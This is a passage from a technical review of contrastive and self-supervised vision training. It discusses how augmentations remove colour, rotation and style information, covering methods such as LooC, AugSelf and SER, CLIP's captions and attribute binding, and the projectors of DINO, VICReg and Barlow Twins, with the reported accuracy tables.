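| MoCo without rotation | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo, each view rotated separately | 43.3% | 79.4% |
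| MoCo, both views rotated by the same angle | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| LooC with rotation | 65.2% | 80.2% |

Rotating the views separately lowered the backbone's accuracy by nearly 18 points on orientation and slightly on objects. SimCLR's original readout tests did not include this comparison.

The third row is harder to explain by uneven augmentation alone. When both views have the same angle, orientation could help to match them, yet the encoder kept little more orientation information than before. Xiao and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of training images cannot easily undo the loss. Feature suppression is another possible explanation.

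### A separate space for each augmentation

LooC, short for leave-one-out contrastive learning, is Xiao and colleagues' remedy. It trains several output spaces, and all but one of them must keep a property that augmentation changes. With colour jitter and rotation, training works as follows:

1. Make two views of an image, an anchor and a partner, with separate random colours and angles.
2. Make a third view with the anchor's colours but a new angle, and a fourth with the anchor's angle but new colours.
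3. Pass all four views through the backbone, then through three projectors, each leading to its own space.
4. In the general space, pull the anchor towards its partner, as usual.
5. In the colour space, pull the anchor towards the view with the same colours. Push it away from views of other images, and also from the views of the same image with different colours.
6. Do the same for orientation in the rotation space, then average the three losses.

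In the colour space, a red view and a blue view of the same mug are now negatives, so the encoder has to represent colour to tell them apart. All three spaces share a backbone, so it must keep both colour and orientation. Users can use the backbone output or, in a variant called LooC++, join features from all the branches.

Xiao and colleagues trained these encoders on ImageNet100 and tested them on other datasets. The flower classifiers had ten labelled examples per species:

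| Method | Augmentations with their own space | ImageNet100 | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | None | 81.0% | 36.7% | 77.3% |
| LooC | Colour | 81.1% | 40.1% | 77.6% |
| LooC | Rotation | 80.2% | 38.8% | 79.3% |
| LooC | Colour and rotation | 79.2% | 39.6% | 80.8% |
| LooC++ | Colour and rotation | 81.2% | 39.3% | 78.8% |

An embedding space that preserves colour helped most with birds, and one that preserves rotation helped more with flowers. Using both spaces lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by 1.8 points, which LooC++ recovered. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of about 1,000 species, accuracy was 36.2% with MoCo, 44.0% with LooC and 46.1% with LooC++.

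Much of the iNaturalist gain may not come from the leave-one-out losses. Xiao and colleagues also tested adding texture changes as a third augmentation, and gave MoCo the same augmentations and a similar set of branches. MoCo reached 43.4%, compared with 45.9% for LooC++. The extra augmentations and larger network therefore produced most of the improvement over the original 36.2%.

The branches seem to specialise, and no single choice of which variation to ignore was best for every task. With LooC++ trained on all three augmentations, adding the colour branch to the general one raised iNaturalist accuracy from 38.5% to 42.9%, but ImageNet100 accuracy only from 78.5% to 79.7%. On corrupted images, the rotation branch helped but the texture branch hurt.

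LooC needs an extra view for every property it protects. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) adapts LooC to music and avoids these extra views by recording which augmentations each sample received. In the space for a given augmentation, two samples of the same recording form a positive pair only if neither received that augmentation. Rusak and colleagues note that their own training on several sets of augmentations resembles LooC, except that it uses a single output space.

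### Predicting how the views differ

AugSelf, the method of Lee, Lee and colleagues, keeps the usual two views and adds a prediction task:

1. Record how each view was made, such as the position and size of its crop and the change in its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.
2. Give the backbone vectors of both views to a small extra network.
3. Train this network and the backbone to predict the difference between the two sets of settings.
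4. Add the prediction error to the ordinary loss, and discard the extra network after training.

The extra network can predict that one view is redder than the other only if the backbone vectors encode the colours of both. The projector can still discard colour before the ordinary loss is computed.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained with SimSiam on STL-10. The leaf-disease test has five classes, with either one or five labelled examples of each:

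| Test | SimSiam | With AugSelf |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in STL-10 | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| Flower species | 59.2% | 72.2% |
| Types of food | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| Leaf disease, one example per class | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Leaf disease, five examples per class | 76.0% | 81.1% |
| Which of six orders the colour channels are in | 24.7% | 60.5% |
| Which of four ways up | 59.1% | 64.6% |

Neither encoder had seen reordered colour channels or rotated images during training. Guessing the channel order gives 16.7% accuracy, so SimSiam had kept little of the information needed to recognise it.

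Leaf colour helps diagnose plant disease, so the standard recipe can remove part of the signal. A colour change can make a sick leaf look healthy while leaving it recognisable as a leaf. AugSelf predicted both colour changes and crops in these tests, so the leaf results don't isolate the effect of colour. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested the two separately on flowers. Predicting colour changes alone raised accuracy to 71.1%, while predicting crops alone raised it to only 62.1%.

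AugSelf also reduced the error in predicting the box around a bird, by 27% with SimSiam features and 12% with MoCo features. With SimCLR, it raised flower classification accuracy from 56.2% to 64.3% and left STL-10 accuracy almost unchanged.

On ImageNet100, AugSelf raised object accuracy from 81.0% to 82.4% with MoCo and from 81.6% to 82.6% with SimSiam. AnInfoNCE had lowered accuracy by about nine points on the full ImageNet. The datasets and training methods differ, but AugSelf's gains show that keeping more information about augmentation need not make objects harder to recognise.

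Accuracy improved in 42 of 44 comparisons across two training datasets and two methods, but fell for car models with SimSiam and for aircraft with MoCo, both after training on ImageNet100. On the bird dataset, AugSelf improved on its MoCo baseline by 4.8 points, compared with 3.4 for LooC's colour version. But Lee, Lee and colleagues could not reproduce LooC's baseline on birds or flowers, so even the gains are only roughly comparable.

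### Predicting rotation instead of ignoring it

AugSelf predicts changes that the ordinary loss also tries to ignore. Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, instead give each transformation one treatment: the encoder either ignores it or predicts it. They describe this with equivariance, which means that transforming the input changes the vector in a regular way:

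$$f(T_g(x))=T'_g(f(x)).$$

$T_g$ is a transformation of the image, such as a quarter turn, and $T'_g$ is the corresponding change to the vector. If $T'_g$ leaves every vector unchanged, the encoder is invariant to the transformation and discards information about it. Otherwise, the vectors are sensitive to it.

They leave rotation out of the views used by the ordinary loss. They then take a smaller crop, turn it to all four angles, and train a classifier to predict each angle from the backbone's vectors. The classifier's loss also trains the backbone. Predicting angles encourages sensitivity to rotation, but doesn't guarantee that the vectors change in the regular way the equation requires.

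On CIFAR-10, SimCLR's linear probe accuracy was 92.0% without rotation. It fell to 86.3% when the encoder was trained to ignore rotation and rose to 94.1% when the encoder was trained to predict it. Training half of the vector to ignore rotation and the other half to predict it gave 91.3%. Predicting rotation helped less on ImageNet, raising accuracy from 67.3% to 68.3% after 100 epochs and from 71.9% to 72.5% after 800.

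Here, keeping orientation helped with a task that doesn't require it. One likely reason is that a model often has to recognise what a photograph shows to tell which way up it is. Predicting vertical flips, shuffled quarters of the image, blur and inverted colours also helped, but for horizontal flips and greyscale, ignoring the change worked better than predicting it. Dangovski and colleagues observe that the useful transformations disturb the natural state of the data, as turning a photograph upside down does. *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning* (2024) examines the same seven transformations, including rotation, because their effects differ so much.

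The benefit can also depend on what else the encoder learns. Lee, Lee and colleagues found that a network trained only to predict blur had worse features for flowers than an untrained network. Dangovski and colleagues combined blur prediction with contrastive training on crops, which already taught the encoder to recognise objects.

Dangovski and colleagues also tested photonic crystals, materials whose repeating structure controls light. The network had to predict a crystal's density of states, a physical property that doesn't change when the repeating pattern shifts or turns. For one set of crystals, adding half-cell shifts to SimCLR's augmentations raised the error from 0.987% to 0.999%, while training the encoder to predict the shifts lowered it to 0.974%. Quarter turns had a similar effect on another set. The differences are small, but they suggest that training an encoder to ignore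 a transformation may not help even when the correct answer doesn't depend on it.

### Keeping position in an earlier layer

More recent work addresses where in the network to keep this information. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*, found that applying an equivariance loss closer to the output of a vision transformer made the vectors change more predictably under rotation and similar changes, but lowered ImageNet accuracy. They therefore left the ordinary loss at the output and moved the equivariance loss to an intermediate layer.

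A vision transformer divides an image into small square patches. At the chosen layer, each patch still has its own vector, so the vectors form a grid that matches the image. The method, called SER, uses this grid:

1. Divide each batch into two parts. One part receives the usual augmentations, and the other receives quarter turns, flips and stretching instead of crops. Both parts keep the usual colour changes.
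2. For each image in the second part, work out the geometric change that turns its first view into its second.
3. Apply the same change to the first view's grid of vectors. For a quarter turn, this simply moves each vector to a new place in the grid.
4. Use a contrastive loss to match each vector with the one in the same place in the second view's grid, with patches from other images as negatives.
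5. Apply the ordinary loss to the final output for both parts of the batch.

SER raised MoCo v3's ImageNet accuracy by 0.84 percentage points and its object detection score with a frozen backbone by 1.7 points, with less than 1% more computation. Moving AugSelf's prediction task to an intermediate layer also improved its ImageNet accuracy, so the choice of layer seems to matter for losses other than SER's.

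SER preserves geometric information, but not colour. The two grids come from views with different colour changes, so matching their patches tends to make the intermediate layer less sensitive to those changes. Lee, Kim and colleagues present this as a possible source of robustness. It could also make flowers or diseased leaves harder to recognise, and a gain in object detection isn't evidence that the encoder would recognise them better.

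All the methods that predict or copy an augmentation's settings need to know those settings. This is easy for a rotation but difficult for natural pairs such as successive video frames. AdaSSL does not need the settings, and Zhang and colleagues report that it also recovered fine-grained image features better than the methods they compared it with.

### Crops that lose the object

Standard augmentation can also remove the object class, the property that the SimCLR recipe aims to preserve. *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog photograph whose crops look like a dog, a ship, fog and a blanket. Training treats all four as views of the same thing. Chen and colleagues define the labelling error $\alpha$ as the probability that a view's true class differs from the original image's class, although contrastive training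 uses no labels.

Weaker crops reduce this error but can create another problem. If a crop of one dog resembles a crop of another, the overlap helps the encoder to place the two dogs together. Chen, Chen and colleagues represent such overlaps as a graph, in which two views are joined if the same image could have produced both. For a contrastive loss similar to InfoNCE, they prove that the best encoder allows a linear classifier with

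$$\text{classification error}\le\frac{4\alpha}{\lambda}+8\alpha.$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how well connected the graph is, allowing for the number of output dimensions. Strong crops can raise $\lambda$ by creating more overlaps, but they also raise $\alpha$. This fits the inverted U that Tian and colleagues found for crop size. The bound is loose. Since $\lambda$ is at most 2, the right-hand side is at least $10\alpha$, so the bound gives no guarantee once a tenth of the views have the wrong class.

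To reduce the labelling error, Chen, Chen and colleagues simplify each image before augmenting it. They treat the image as a matrix, compute its singular values and keep only the largest $q$. This removes fine detail, which they assume is mostly irrelevant to the class. On CIFAR-10, whose images have 32 singular values per colour channel, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 68.8% to 69.9% with $q=20$ and fell to 68.3% with $q=10$. On STL-10, it rose from 71.5% to 73.1% with $q=90$ and fell to 67.5% with $q=10$. Keeping 30 values improved CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.5 to 2 points under seven other sets of augmentations.

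Simplification may have produced these gains by removing fine patterns that helped the encoder match views without recognising the object, rather than by reducing the number of crops with the wrong class. Removing the two weakest singular values barely changes how an image looks, and a crop that misses the dog still misses it afterwards. Measuring the class of the crops before and after simplification would distinguish these explanations, but the only reported results are the accuracies of the trained encoders.

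## Image-text models and large vision encoders

Many current vision systems build on CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, or on large self-supervised encoders such as the DINO family. Their training pairs differ from SimCLR's but still keep some factors fixed and vary others, so a similar loss of information should occur. The evidence for this is mixed. CLIP's similarity scores barely depend on which object has which colour, and artistic style has little effect on which images CLIP or DINOv3 places close together. However, simple probes have recovered both kinds of information from the vectors of frozen encoders.

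### A caption as the second view

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trains an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$ together. For a batch of $K$ images $x_i$ with captions $t_i$, it minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\ln\frac{e^{f(x_i)\cdot g(t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{f(x_i)\cdot g(t_j)/\tau}}+\ln\frac{e^{f(x_i)\cdot g(t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{f(x_j)\cdot g(t_i)/\tau}}\right].$$

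This is InfoNCE in both directions. The first term trains the model to match an image to its caption among all the captions in the batch, and the second trains it to match a caption to its image among all the images.

In image-text models, the caption replaces the second augmented view. "A mug on a table" specifies the kind of object but not its hue, angle or sharpness. CLIP's only image augmentation is a random crop, so most of the unevenness comes from which details captions include.

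Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) extended the content and style theorem to such pairs in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*. Images and captions may now have different generators, and each may have factors of its own, such as camera noise or phrasing. The theorem concerns smooth encoders with as many outputs as there are content factors. If they minimise

$$\mathbb E\,|f(x)-g(t)|-\tfrac12\big[H(f(x))+H(g(t))\big],$$

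they recover the content factors as a block and exclude everything else. An image encoder that responded to camera noise would produce vectors that the text encoder could not match, because the caption contains no trace of the noise.

In simulations, the $R^2$ for content was at least 0.95, and factors specific to images or text scored 0.00. Style also scored 0.00 when all factors were independent, but 0.87 when it depended causally on content.

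Daunhawer and colleagues rendered coloured objects and wrote captions for them. The captions always gave the object's shape and position. They named its colour imprecisely, using a palette chosen at random from three, and never mentioned rotation, lighting or background. Shape and position could be recovered from the image vectors unless the vectors had fewer than three or four dimensions. Rotation, spotlight position and background colour were mostly lost at every vector size. When von Kügelgen and colleagues trained an encoder with small crops as the only augmentation, it instead kept background hue and lost the object's class.

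The encoder kept object colour when its output had enough dimensions, partly because colour depended on position. Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that an encoder with spare capacity can keep any factor that image and text share, even if they share it imperfectly. CLIP's vectors have at least 512 dimensions, so occasional mentions of colour in the text could be enough for CLIP to keep some colour information.

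### Captions that omit or misstate factors

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, distinguish two faults in captions. Selection bias omits a factor, and perturbation bias sometimes gives a factor the wrong value. A caption that calls a large black cat "a red cat" omits its size and misstates its colour.

They prove that encoders that minimise the same kind of loss depend only on the factors that captions always mention and never misstate. More training data of the same kind does not change this. Their guarantee for these factors is only local. Small changes in the factors almost always change the vector, but two very different shapes could still get the same vector.

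Their experiments on photographs of objects moved by a robotic arm agreed with the theorem. Probes predicted the factors that captions described reliably and did poorly on the others. The captions gave each perturbed factor a random value 90% of the time. The theorem implies that rare misstatements would also remove a factor, but the experiments didn't test that. Eastwood and colleagues found that, with augmented image pairs, a standard contrastive loss removed much less style when the augmentations were weaker.

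Omissions can also help. In simulations, mentioning more factors in the captions improved predictions on data like the training data. When the distribution of some factors shifted at test time, leaving out suitable factors improved classification. *TIB* (2026), a study of how image-text models attribute their matches, introduces the same two faults into test captions for Flickr8k photographs by deleting one to three elements of a caption or replacing one, although some replacements are synonyms that keep the meaning.

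Cai and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M, a large web dataset, for 146 visual concepts in 15 groups. On average, 1.63% of captions mentioned a given object and 2.16% a given colour, compared with 0.0118% for a given kind of photo editing. Two OpenCLIP models trained on this dataset recognised animals and objects better than emotions or personality traits, which captions rarely mention. But emotions and traits are also harder to see, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to captions.

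### Why objects dominate

Colour words are at least as common as object words in these captions, so word counts alone can't explain a preference for objects. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that the preference depends on how often captions mention something when it is present. Red appears in many photographs, but their captions usually don't mention it. Dogs appear in far fewer, but when one does, the caption will probably mention it.

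The image encoder has to produce its vector without knowing what the caption says. Suppose captions always name the shape but name the hue only 20% of the time, and the image vector is proportional to $(1,w)$, where $w$ is the weight on hue. The text encoder can match this vector exactly if the caption names the hue, and otherwise outputs $(1,0)$. The average similarity is then

$$0.2+\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{1+w^2}},$$

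which is 0.77 for $w=1$ and 0.97 for $w=0.3$. A small weight therefore costs little alignment and still lets the encoder use hue when the caption mentions it. The hue remains readable, but it has only 9% of the variance of shape if the two vary equally.

Schrodi and colleagues tested the idea on images of digits with varying colour, size and thickness. They trained five models, each on captions that always named a different factor, and every model's similarities favoured the factor its captions always named. Describing more attributes in each caption reduced the bias towards digits and raised accuracy.

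They also compared 98 public image-text models, measuring object bias by how much more a shared object increased the similarity of two images than a shared attribute did. Most models favoured objects, but the bias had no clear relation to accuracy at recognising attributes. Models that recognised objects more accurately also tended to recognise attributes more accurately. Attributes can therefore have little effect on a model's similarities even if the model is not unusually bad at recognising them.

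Images and captions occupy separate regions of CLIP's space, and Schrodi and colleagues found that two dimensions were enough to separate them perfectly. The dimensions that differ most between images and captions vary a lot within one group and hardly at all within the other. A spectrum computed from images alone could therefore make a dimension look collapsed even though it varies among captions.

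### Attribute binding and word order

Rusak and colleagues argue that CLIP-based models are weak at low-level vision, scene composition and attribute binding (linking each attribute to the right object) because InfoNCE discards style factors. A later experiment points to a different explanation for the weakness in attribute binding.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, used images of two objects, such as an orange square and a blue triangle. CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. They also trained linear probes to name a given object's attribute from the image vector or the text vector alone. The first two columns of scores have a guessing level of 0.50:

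| Dataset | Correct caption, CLIP | Correct caption, with linear map | Probe, image | Probe, text | Probe, guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple shapes) | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, no position cue) | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

CLIP chose captions with near-chance accuracy, even though its image and text vectors both contained the binding. For the second column, Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained one matrix $A$, which changed the score to $f(x)\cdot A\,g(t)$. A linear map cannot add information about the image, so the failure lay in how CLIP compared the two vectors.

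A high probe score can overstate how much information a vector contains about binding, meaning which attributes belong to which object. If the vector encodes which two colours are present but not which object has which, a probe can still be right about half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained control encoders only to list the attributes present. On CLEVR, probes scored 0.66 on the control's image vectors, well below CLIP's 0.96. Binding is harder to read in crowded scenes, where the image probe's accuracy fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many.

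The negatives used in training explain CLIP's failure to match colours to objects better than uneven variation does, since correct captions do state which object is which colour. A batch of web captions rarely contains two that differ only in a colour swap, so CLIP can pick the right caption from the objects and colours it mentions, without matching them. This resembles feature suppression, except that each vector still contains the information about which colour goes with which object, and only the comparison between vectors misses it. The linear map was trained with swapped captions as extra negatives, so it had to use that information.

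The same approach helped with real photographs and word order. The scores below are for a smaller CLIP model, with a map trained on COCO, a set of captioned photographs. NegCLIP retrains all of CLIP's weights with altered captions as negatives:

| Test | CLIP | With linear map | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Relations between objects | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Word order, Flickr captions | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
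| Word order, COCO captions | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Attributes improved least, even with full retraining, so binding may be harder to recover in photographs than in the synthetic scenes. The map also slightly lowered accuracy at classifying single objects. Rusak and colleagues found a similar but larger trade-off with AnInfoNCE.

### Artistic style and camera traces

*Neural Scene Designer* (2025), an image-editing study, offers some evidence that CLIP loses style information. When it replaced its style module with CLIP's image encoder and a trainable adapter, the edited regions matched the style of their surroundings much less closely. But the original module was trained specifically to represent style, so CLIP could do worse at this task even if its vectors retain style information.

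*Interpreting style–content parsing in vision–language models* (2025) reports the opposite emphasis in a large vision-language model. The model's vision encoder strongly preserved style while becoming more selective for content in later layers. The language pathway then amplified content at the expense of style. Prompts could shift this balance only modestly.

*Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style*, a University of Toronto study, helps to reconcile these findings. It applied 1,000 artistic styles to pictures of everyday objects and passed the resulting images through five frozen vision transformers: CLIP, DINOv3, BEiT3, a masked autoencoder and a network trained with labels. In the late layers of all five, an image's nearest neighbour had the same style less than 1% of the time. After a single trained linear map from 768 dimensions to 256, the nearest neighbour had the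 same style about 88% of the time, although it is unclear from the summary which encoder this result is for.

Raw similarity and trained probes can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about how much style the same vectors encode. Objects determine the nearest neighbours because they account for most of the difference between vectors, but a probe can learn to give more weight to the directions that encode style. An image-editing system that relies on overall similarity would capture little of the style information that a classifier might recover with enough labelled examples.

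Some encoders even retain properties that no caption would normally mention. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that JPEG compression and the camera model affect which images an encoder treats as similar. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) attributes this to the training data. In both ImageNet and LAION, such technical properties correlate with what the images show, so they can help predict a label or caption. Models trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, where the correlations are stronger, were more sensitive to these properties than models trained on standard ImageNet. The retained traces interfered with recognising what an image showed.

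### Failures in the language model

A vision-language model can also fail at a stage after the vision encoder. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models with direct readouts of their vision encoders on tasks including judging depth and finding the same point in two images. The full models did far worse than the readouts, often close to chance.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu and colleagues tested three possible causes. Probes at every layer were about as accurate as probes on the vision encoder, so the visual information had not deteriorated inside the model. Tuning the prompt helped only slightly. Fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the vision encoder or the layers that connect the two. It also reduced the model's bias towards particular multiple-choice answers the most.

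Liu et al. (2026) found in *Seeing but Not Believing* that deep layers often attended to the right part of the image even when the answer was wrong. Masking the features from the rest of the image improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without further training.

Other failures have less certain causes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered classic visual illusions so that the correct answer changed, but many models still gave the familiar answer. The paper lists entangled visual features, low resolution and reliance on language patterns as possible reasons. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research that attributes difficulty with basic shapes to the language model, even when the encoder's features are adequate.

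A wrong answer from a vision-language model is therefore weak evidence that contrastive training removed the relevant factor. Newer systems may also do better on these tests, whether or not their vision encoders retain more information.

### How large self-supervised encoders make views

DINO, which Meta introduced in 2021, compares crops of one image without using negatives. A student network receives large and small crops and learns to match the output of a teacher network, which receives only the large ones. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. DINO also changes colours and blurs images, so it alters much the same factors as SimCLR does.

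DINO has no negatives to push vectors apart, so it needs other ways to prevent complete collapse. It subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs to stop one dimension from dominating, and sharpens them with a low temperature to stop them from becoming uniform across dimensions.

Later versions of DINO add objectives that act on small patches of the image. DINOv2 hides some patches from the student and trains it to predict the teacher's outputs for them. It also pushes each image's vector away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. DINOv3 adds a loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier checkpoint, because patch-level detail otherwise deteriorates during long training.

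Joint-embedding predictive models create their pairs differently. I-JEPA uses the visible part of an image and the positions of hidden blocks to predict those blocks' vectors. A teacher, again a moving average, computes the vectors to be predicted. I-JEPA does not alter colours, so the visible part can help predict the colours of the hidden part. The theory of uneven augmentation suggests that I-JEPA should retain more colour information than DINO, though it can still ignore details that are hard to predict because it predicts vectors instead of pixels.

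VICReg, Barlow Twins and LeJEPA directly force embeddings to spread evenly across dimensions. This discourages empty dimensions but doesn't determine which factors the dimensions encode. In Kakati's LeJEPA encoders, factors became less readable even as the effective rank rose.

### Projectors that compress or spread

Chaudhry extended the geometric account of the projector to public models released with their projectors: first-generation DINO, VICReg and Barlow Twins. Chaudhry enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 224 pixels and gradually changed each one in 12 steps, by rotating it up to 45 degrees or by altering its hue, saturation or blur. The table compares the altered copies before and after the projector, averaged over 50 image sequences:

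| Model and change | Effective rank of the copies | Variance of the copies (hundredths) | Change in cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO transformer, rotation | 3.65 → 2.72 | 512.2 → 0.42 | +0.34 |
| DINO transformer, hue | 6.50 → 3.07 | 224.7 → 0.13 | +0.23 |
| VICReg ResNet-50, rotation | 3.82 → 3.32 | 4.71 → 4.60 | −0.37 |
| VICReg ResNet-50, hue | 6.71 → 4.50 | 2.22 → 1.66 | −0.40 |
| Barlow Twins ResNet-50, rotation | 3.82 → 3.48 | 0.35 → 0.18 | −0.36 |
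| Barlow Twins ResNet-50, hue | 7.06 → 4.42 | 0.14 → 0.07 | −0.39 |

DINO's projector reduced the variance among the copies more than a thousandfold, made them point in more similar directions, and straightened the path from one copy to the next. The VICReg and Barlow Twins projectors changed the variance much less, made the copies less similar, and made the path more curved. Chaudhry attributes the difference to the losses. DINO's loss rewards agreement between views, while the other two also require the outputs to fill many dimensions, so their projectors have to spread vectors out.

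The effective rank of the copies, which measures how many dimensions they occupy, fell in all three models, although Chaudhry describes these two projectors as expanding dimensions. The angle between copies and the curvature of their path increased.

Much of the compression in DINO may also be uniform shrinkage, as in Chaudhry's own CIFAR-10 networks, rather than an effect specific to augmentation. Chaudhry does not report how far apart different images were before and after these projectors, which would reveal such shrinkage. DINO's training recipe changes hue but does not rotate images, yet its projector compressed both hue-shifted and rotated copies enormously. That fits general shrinkage better than removal of only the properties that training changed.

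### Colour, position and texture

Chaudhry's measurements on these public models do not include probes, so they don't show whether hue or orientation could still be decoded from the backbone's features or the projector's output. DINO's backbone responded strongly to changes in both, so it is unlikely to have lost either completely.

When the Toronto researchers turned photographs of scenes into line drawings, DINOv3's nearest neighbour belonged to the right category 97.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% for the masked autoencoder. This is some evidence that DINOv3's similarities depend much less on colour and fine texture than the masked autoencoder's do. But DINOv3's vectors still contained some information about artistic style. Even after the vectors passed through a linear map trained to identify objects, 21 of the 30 mistaken matches shown had the same style as the original image. The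 researchers selected these examples, so the proportion is not an error rate.

Artistic style mixes colour with texture, so these tests can't show which of the two survived. They also don't measure an object's position or include I-JEPA or LeJEPA. To test whether training without colour changes preserves colour information, one would need to train I-JEPA and DINO on the same images and compare how well the same probe recovers an object's hue from each.
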